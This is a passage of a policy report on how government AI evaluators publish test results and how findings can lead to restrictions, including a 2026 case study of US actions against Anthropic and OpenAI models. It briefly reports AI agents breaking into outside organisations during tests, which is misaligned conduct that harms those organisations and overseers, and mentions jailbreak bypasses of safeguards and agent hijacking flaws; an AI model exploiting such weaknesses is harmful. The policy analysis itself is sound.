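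Finally, if an evaluation body publishes regularly, people can notice when a result is missing. When CAISI's measure of Communist Party narratives disappeared from its reports in 2026, a member of Congress asked why.

### Reasons for keeping results secret

A criminal could follow a detailed account of how testers got a model to attack a computer. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the weakness before publication, so a short delay may be enough. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and described them publicly later.

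Delay offers less protection when the weights are public, because nobody can force the people who have downloaded a model to install a fix. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. Publishing this result could help a criminal choose a model, but a criminal could also learn it by trying the model. CAISI was more careful with biology, where it published the share of sensitive questions that the model answered but kept the questions private.

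Publishing results could also reveal trade secrets. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and competitors could use the scores to judge how strong a developer's next product will be. Investors would also be interested in test results. Z.ai, for example, is listed in Hong Kong, and CAISI's report put its market value at $65 billion. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, so CAISI cannot freely publish some of this information.

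Developers might also share less with CAISI if they expected bad publicity. According to NIST, developers now frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and an unhappy developer could stop doing so. This risk may help explain why CAISI mostly publishes reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without the developers' cooperation.

These are good reasons to hide attack methods, test questions and, for a while, the results for an unreleased product, but weak reasons to hide the overall result for a model that millions of people already use.

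### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works for the White House and is not in CAISI's chain of command. The pause was to last while the government implemented the president's order of 2 June, and came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

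A pause is defensible while agencies set up new tests, some of them classified. But this one went further than the reported concern required, since CAISI's latest report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, wasn't a guide to carrying out attacks. Rivalry may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House gave the Journal only a general statement that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

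The administration had already removed other information about the testing. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and then to CAISI's website. The White House has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

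CAISI had never published much. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its public assessments in 2025 and 2026 were mainly of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. In late 2024, under its old name, it had also published joint tests with AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public therefore lost fewer reports to the halt than it might seem. The larger change was that officials outside CAISI had decided what it could publish, without issuing a public order that anyone could challenge.

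### Objections from Congress

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help researchers and companies outside government understand the models and test them better. But he asked the administration to allow publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves officials plenty of room to refuse.

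Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for blocking the reports, removing the information about the agreements and replacing CAISI's directors. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Under the president's AI Action Plan, CAISI was already supposed to publish the results of such tests "as appropriate".

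Khanna's letter links the missing propaganda results to wider trouble at CAISI, but the June halt can't fully explain their absence, because CAISI had already left propaganda results out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report on 1 May. The halt was also evidently incomplete, since the letter quotes an assessment that CAISI published in July.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but no public reply has emerged. The department has a poor record of answering such requests. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that it had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

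Members of the minority party can ask questions but usually can't compel answers. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas starting in January. Bardella (2026) noted in *THE REPORT* that some of the Democrats' letters to the administration already set January deadlines.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI has kept publishing some of its research, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, about five weeks after news of the halt, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the latest document, a draft guide to measuring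 how much a model helps its users.

None of the listed items since June is a report on an American model. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, or the pause may have ended and CAISI may have resumed its earlier practice. Outsiders can't tell which without a written order.

These reports still include American models as comparisons, but don't always name them. The GLM-5.2 assessment names them and gives their scores. The text on Kimi K3 refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi. A business can't use an average of unnamed models to choose between American products.

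The reports do not seem slanted against the Chinese models they assess. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking and that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. The way the reports were edited is less reassuring. In a summary, CAISI (2026) said it completed the assessment on 8 July, but the full report includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after that date. NIST also updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August without noting what had changed. Both edits may have been harmless, and a short list of changes would let readers check.

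### How AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more than CAISI and has presented its results in several ways. In May 2024 it released results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could see how capable the models were but not who had made them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from two years of testing. More recently, it published results by name for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Combined or anonymous results protect developers and still show the public how quickly a danger is growing, but they can't help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to use.

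Developers publish some of AISI's findings on American models in system cards or model cards, which usually accompany a model's release and describe how the company tested it and what it found. Transformer noted AISI's discoveries in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. These discoveries give readers specific information, often about problems the company has had a chance to fix.

However, the developer writes the card and can describe a finding gently, leave it out, or fail to mention tests AISI didn't have time to run. AISI could solve this by publishing its own short summary on the day of each release.

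It's unclear who would make the final decision about such a summary. Officials in AISI's parent department, and ultimately ministers, can decide what it publishes. Developers also have influence because they can withdraw access. No law requires AISI to publish its findings. People can request documents under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but the Act has exemptions for national security and commercial interests. AISI therefore publishes only by custom, and a minister could end that custom as quietly as American officials stopped CAISI's reports.

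### Lessons from official statistics

Governments face a similar temptation with unemployment and inflation figures, which can embarrass them just before an election. Many countries therefore don't let politicians choose when these figures are released. British statisticians announce release dates in advance, and a 2008 order generally limits ministers' early access to UK government statistics to 24 hours. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its own figures.

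American statistical agencies also publish a calendar for their main economic figures. The president can see the numbers shortly before release, but officials must not comment on them until afterwards. Even brief access can cause trouble. In June 2018, about an hour before the employment figures came out, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to them. The figures were good, as some traders had guessed from his message.

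An AI evaluator can't set its publication dates a year ahead because developers decide when to launch their models, but it could promise to publish a summary within a fixed time after each launch. It could also give ministers the report only a day early and ask them to wait before commenting. Lutnick used the first DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI while CAISI was cautioning that the results were preliminary and did not endorse any system, as MeriTalk reported. A few hours' delay would have let people read the evaluation before they heard his comments.

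A dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics shows the limits of such rules. On 1 August 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her to a four-year term by 86 votes to 8, but the president could still remove her.

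The release rules protected the figures. The bureau published them on the planned day, and the president dismissed its head only afterwards. A month later, its staff reported more bad news, announcing that employers had added just 22,000 jobs in August and that employment had fallen in June. The dismissal may still do harm, because a future commissioner may be more cautious about methods or revisions that the public never sees. At CAISI in June, a private instruction was enough, but similar rules would at least have forced officials to break a public promise.

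Governments can also publish a finding too eagerly. In August 2026 the Census Bureau released an analysis of voting by noncitizens in the 2020 election, and President Trump said it proved that he had won. House Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded its withdrawal and complained that it did not fully list the data it used. They are the president's political opponents, but anyone can check that complaint. An evaluator under pressure could similarly issue a poorly documented report on a disfavoured company's model just before the government blocked the model. Requiring evaluators to publish their method with every result would make this harder.

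### A graded scheme for publication

An evaluator can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report already does this. It includes full scores and a long description of the methods but leaves out private test questions. A general rule could do the same. The periods in this table are only examples, but 90 days is a familiar limit in computer security. Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

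| Information | When the public gets it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place, the model's version and who tested it | Within 30 days of the model's public release | Nobody |
| The method and the overall result | At the same time | Nobody |
| How testers got past a safeguard | When the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days | The evaluator's head, who must give written reasons |
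| Attack steps, dangerous recipes and secret test questions | When they are no longer dangerous or in use | The evaluator's head, with a yearly review by outside experts |
| Any decision to withhold something | Immediately | Nobody |

The last row would have mattered most in June. A public entry would have stated who gave the instruction, whether Cairncross or someone else, which reports it covered, the reason for it, and the date it would lapse. Officials could have renewed the instruction, but only openly. Members of Congress could receive the withheld material in private to check whether the reason was genuine.

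Developers could fairly object that a 30-day deadline would sometimes produce hurried work. In those cases, the evaluator could publish a result labeled as preliminary, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3. Unreleased models need a different deadline, because even disclosing that a test took place might reveal a company's plans. The evaluator could wait until the launch or, if the company cancels the model, publish an anonymous entry after a year.

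Occasionally the overall result may be dangerous to publish. If testers found that a widely available model could reliably disable power grids, announcing it might prompt attackers to use the model before anyone could respond. A government would need an emergency exception to withhold such results, and would be tempted to use it for findings that were merely awkward. The exception would be safer if it required a second signature from someone outside the government of the day, such as a judge, and expired after a few weeks unless both signatories renewed it.

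## Choosing how a test result may lead to a restriction

A test result has no legal effect by itself. To restrict a model, officials need either a legal power or enough influence over the developer to get its agreement. The EU and the United States have four such routes between them, and members of Congress have proposed a fifth. Officials can use most of these routes without a test result.

| Route | Who decides | Does it require a finding? | Main limit |
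|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Only for measures to reduce a risk | Measures must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| US export control | Commerce Department | No | Applies only to exports and foreign users |
| US purchasing ban | Congress or the agencies that buy | No | Applies only to the government and its contractors |
| US voluntary review | The NSA's director labels the model; the developer decides whether to take part | Yes, for the label | Access of up to 30 days, and no licensing |
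| US bills on mandatory testing | Depends on the bill | Yes | Not yet law |

China's registration rules, which make passing a test a condition of launch, are stricter than any of these.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from any developer of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can also run its own evaluation of a model if the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert, which needs only a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute's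 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask for a model's weights and for the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer stop logging the officials' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

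The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may then request. It can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests in name only, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

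The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission could remove a model without the finding it would need to ask for a better filter. A court might well expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission hasn't yet used the clause, so no court has had to decide this question.

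The July rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market as soon as the developer appears to have broken the Act, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Article 93 doesn't mention such emergency orders. PPC Land described a draft of the July rules as procedural, with no new substantive obligations. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators didn't grant it.

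The AI Office can also take a milder approach and hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This could be a sensible response to an uncertain finding, because the model would stay available while the developer improved its safeguards.

The Commission's powers could extend to political content. According to Fortune (2026), the systemic risks the Commission names include cyberattacks, chemical weapons, and "harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights". An evaluator could test for manipulation by measuring how much a model changes people's minds, which is a capability test. It could also check which opinions the model promotes, in which case the Commission would be judging the model's politics.

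### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Legislators amended the AI Act that year, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's online text of the Act marks amendments and shows none to Articles 92 and 93. For models released before August 2025, the Commission can't fully enforce the rules until August 2027, according to PPC Land.

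The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Lawyers said that because the Act exempts research, it may not cover a model that a company is still testing.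 If they are right, the Commission may have to wait until a dangerous model is on sale before it can act.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, it was still asking the two companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also described an open letter in which three campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

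There are several reasons for the slow start. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses its formal powers if these fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). It is also short of staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety. A recall would also carry political risks. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

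For now, the EU seems more likely to use its powers too little than to abuse them. But a power can influence a company before anyone uses it. IAPP reported that earlier in 2026, when Anthropic was reluctant to let EU institutions test Claude Mythos, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

### Export-control letters

The US government can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or shares them with foreigners in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items, which applies to every company. It can also privately notify one company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. A letter is much faster to issue than a new public rule, and it does not apply to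 the company's competitors.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had dropped the restrictions by mid-July, as White reported for IAPP, but it could use the same method again.

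The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither ground requires CAISI or anyone else to test the model first.

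Both grounds have weak points. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one. Commerce had previously tried to control models' weights, but never a model itself. The regulation about military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, so even a hospital in Canada needed permission.

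The government could reply that people can easily hide their location online, so a ban on users in China and Russia wouldn't have kept out those countries' intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws, but it questions whether that fear can justify a worldwide licence requirement.

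### Whether remote access is an export

The most important objection to the letter is that customers of a company like Anthropic don't receive a copy of the model. When a customer in Toronto asks Claude a question, the model runs on computers that the company controls, and the company sends only the answer to Canada.

In three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely was not an export, because the software itself never moved. Cloud companies have relied on them ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis in late June. The letter to Anthropic treated remote access as something the bureau could control, without a public rule announcing the change.

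Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't have this power yet. This argument is weaker than the one from the three opinions, because members of Congress sometimes propose a law just to remove a doubt, and a bill that hasn't passed is poor evidence of what an older law means.

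The government's best answer is probably that AI models differ from the software of 2009. A foreigner who used an online accounting program got only financial records, whereas one who uses a model with strong hacking skills may get a working cyberattack, which could do as much harm as a copy of some controlled software. This would justify controlling the attack code, and perhaps the user accounts of people who ask for it, but it less clearly justifies requiring a licence for a foreigner who wants help with an essay.

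If Commerce is right about remote access, any cloud company with foreign customers or employees could need a licence. One of Anthropic's customers has sued over the letter, so a court may have to settle the question.

### Bans on government purchases

A government can also refuse to buy a model and forbid its contractors to use it. The 2025 "woke AI" order relies on this power, and the War Department used it when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

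The latest proposal concerns Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the results of an investigation into American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigators examined the models' origins and training, and whether developers had used unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from someone else's model. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

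The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The chairmen's report has no legal force, so Congress or the administration would have to act to put its recommendations into effect.

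A ban based on a model's country of origin would cover even a Chinese model that did well in CAISI's tests. There is a case for this, since testers may miss a well-hidden backdoor, and a country might not want to depend on a rival's technology even if it is safe. But if those are the reasons, supporters should say so and not present the ban as a result of testing.

The ban would also be harder to apply than it sounds. An American company can download a Chinese model, retrain it and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. Congress would have to decide whether the retrained model still counted as Chinese, and whether contractors could use it for work unrelated to the government. If they couldn't, the ban would affect a large part of the economy, because so many companies have federal contracts.

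### The voluntary review

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up the only existing American route that begins with a test. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough on classified hacking tests to be "covered frontier models", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

The government gets early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The model then goes to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A high score therefore slows the release if the developer cooperates, but if it doesn't, the order gives officials no way to stop the release.

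By its own terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). This protects developers only from a licensing scheme based on the order itself, because officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence.

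Some companies may also feel that they can't refuse. Levi and colleagues warned that a developer that stayed out could have more trouble winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models. Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July whether the scheme was truly voluntary. But if important developers do refuse, the government may never test some of the most dangerous models, a possibility raised in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report added that 30 days might be too short to find every risk.

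The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release the document or give a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the framework itself private, although it is not classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

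In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that officials had shown it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no news of its release has appeared since.

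The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to an unclassified description of who decides what and when. Without such a description, a small developer can't plan for a review, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

Another problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The NSA and other agencies would keep the final decision. This looks modest and workable, because some of these centres already do classified work for the Defense Department and don't depend on money from AI developers.

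### Bills that would require testing

Congress could make testing compulsory before release. The Congressional Research Service mentioned two proposals in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI systems before anyone uses them, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The draft Great American AI Act includes security testing of frontier models.

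The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the proposal that comes closest to making testing a condition of release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. A company that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

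Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer would have to submit to testing but wouldn't have to pass. Officials would get a finding on every important model, including models from developers that now refuse to cooperate, but they would need some other legal power to act on it. A law that also required developers to pass would create a licensing system, and a politically motivated official would have a reason to influence the pass mark.

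Soares reported that some lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to have a "kill switch" so they can shut down their own models in an emergency. This would make a restriction easier to carry out but wouldn't settle who could order one, or on what evidence.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one.

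### Why a failed test should not lead straight to a ban

If a law banned every model that failed a test, even a good test would block more harmless models than dangerous ones.

Imagine 100 new models, of which 5 are truly dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
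|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Passed by the test | 0.5 | 85.5 | 86 |

The test flags 14 models, and 9.5 of them, or about two thirds, are harmless. Harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, 92 percent of the flagged models would be harmless.

A second test would help a lot. If the evaluator retested the 14 flagged models with a different, equally accurate test, about 4 dangerous models and 1 harmless one would fail again. If officials banned only those models, about four in five bans would be justified.

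However, the second test wrongly clears some dangerous models that the first one caught. This almost doubles the number of dangerous models that reach the public, from 0.5 to 0.95 per 100 releases.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 5 | 0 |
| Ban after one failed test | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Ban after two failed tests | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Whether the second test is worth it depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model would do. Compared with banning a model after one failure, waiting for a second test spares 8.55 harmless models from a ban and lets through 0.45 more dangerous ones. A government should wait only if releasing a dangerous model would do less than 19 times (8.55 / 0.45) as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true of a model that helps people write spam, but almost certainly not of one that could help someone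 start a pandemic.

A graded response avoids some of this choice. After one failed test, the developer could release the model only to trusted partners for 30 days while the evaluator ran the second test. This would protect the public from the dangerous models during the retest. It would also delay all 14 flagged models, 9.5 of them needlessly, but a month's delay is a much smaller burden than a ban. After the second test, officials could restrict the 5 models that failed again and ask for stronger safeguards on those with borderline results.

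Officials could also be stricter with open-weight models. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a missed danger does more harm, and it makes sense to require more testing before release.

Nobody yet knows the true share of new models that are dangerous or how often the tests are wrong, and danger is a matter of degree. The second test also works as well as this only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both use the same flawed benchmark, a harmless model that fails one will usually fail the other, so it would be better for the second team to use different tasks and tools.

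### Fixed rules and case-by-case decisions

A government could write down in advance what happens at each score, or leave officials to decide about each model. A fixed, public rule is harder to abuse. If any model above a certain score must be released to trusted partners first, officials can't easily exempt a friendly company or single out a hostile one. Developers also know what to expect and can add safeguards before the test.

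A fixed rule can be wrong for a particular model. A high hacking score is a weaker reason to restrict a model if it has excellent safeguards or if similar models are already available to everyone. Rules also become outdated quickly when models improve every few months, and developers may learn to score just under the limit. Officials can also decide not to enforce a published rule, as the Trump administration did with the export rules for model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

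Case-by-case decisions suit new and urgent dangers. The clearest example is the is-informed letter to Anthropic, which let Commerce act against two models without first writing a rule for the whole industry. The letter also shows the main risk, which is that Commerce can write privately to one company without explaining why its competitors didn't get a letter. The voluntary review has a fixed threshold, but keeping it secret loses much of the benefit of a rule.

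As a middle option, Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that worry it, using a temporary category in the export rules called 0Y521. The same limits would apply to every developer. A listing in this category normally expires after a year unless the department renews it, so an outdated threshold wouldn't stay in force by accident.

For AI models, the safest approach is probably to have a fixed rule for starting an investigation and give officials limited discretion over its outcome. A score above a published level would automatically trigger a second test and a short period of limited release. Officials could then choose between stronger safeguards, a longer delay and a ban, but they would have to give written reasons and explain any difference from how they treated similar models.

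In an emergency, officials would still need to act before anyone had finished a test. They could restrict a model at once, and the restriction would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the evaluation body had reported a finding that supported it. The 14 days should start only when the developer hands over the model, because otherwise a developer could end the restriction by refusing to let anyone test it.

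## Judging a restriction: the US actions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from two companies. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so the company switched both off for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited release lasted 13. Officials weren't applying a published rule in either case, so judging the restrictions requires looking at what officials knew, what they did and how they explained it.

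Five questions are useful here and for judging any other restriction:

1. Have officials stated the harm, with evidence that others can check? Without this, people can't tell a real danger from a pretext.
2. Does the model add to what is already available? Blocking it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.
3. Do officials treat comparable models alike? If they don't, they may be punishing a company instead of reducing a danger.
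4. Did officials have a technical finding before they decided? A finding made afterwards may only serve to justify the decision.
5. Do the scope, the duration and the conditions for lifting the restriction follow from the finding? If not, officials can use it to get something else from the company.

A restriction can do badly on one of these questions and still be right, especially in an emergency, but outsiders have little reason to trust one that does badly on most of them.

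### The objection to wider access in spring

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model first to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before hackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic consulted US security agencies on this.

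At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

Anthropic complied with the objection, although it is unclear what legal power the White House had to enforce it. The blogger TheZvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thought it would have been unwise for the company to test this. He also relayed a warning from the policy analyst Neil Chilson that a White House veto set a worrying precedent, even if this one did little harm.

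The government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off one global telecommunications company at the government's request. The White House says it threatened export controls at this point, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company acted without a threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

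### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

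Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026): Anthropic had told officials the date several times, and they had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials about it, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the issue during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Politico's account (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a source who said that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a crackdown, but it also develops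 its own models.

Senior officials met the next morning. They later said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," one told Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. According to an Anthropic source, the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

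Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to officials on three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises the president on technology, said Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

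The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence for any foreigner to access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut out everyone. However, the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

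More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### The partial return and the end of the order

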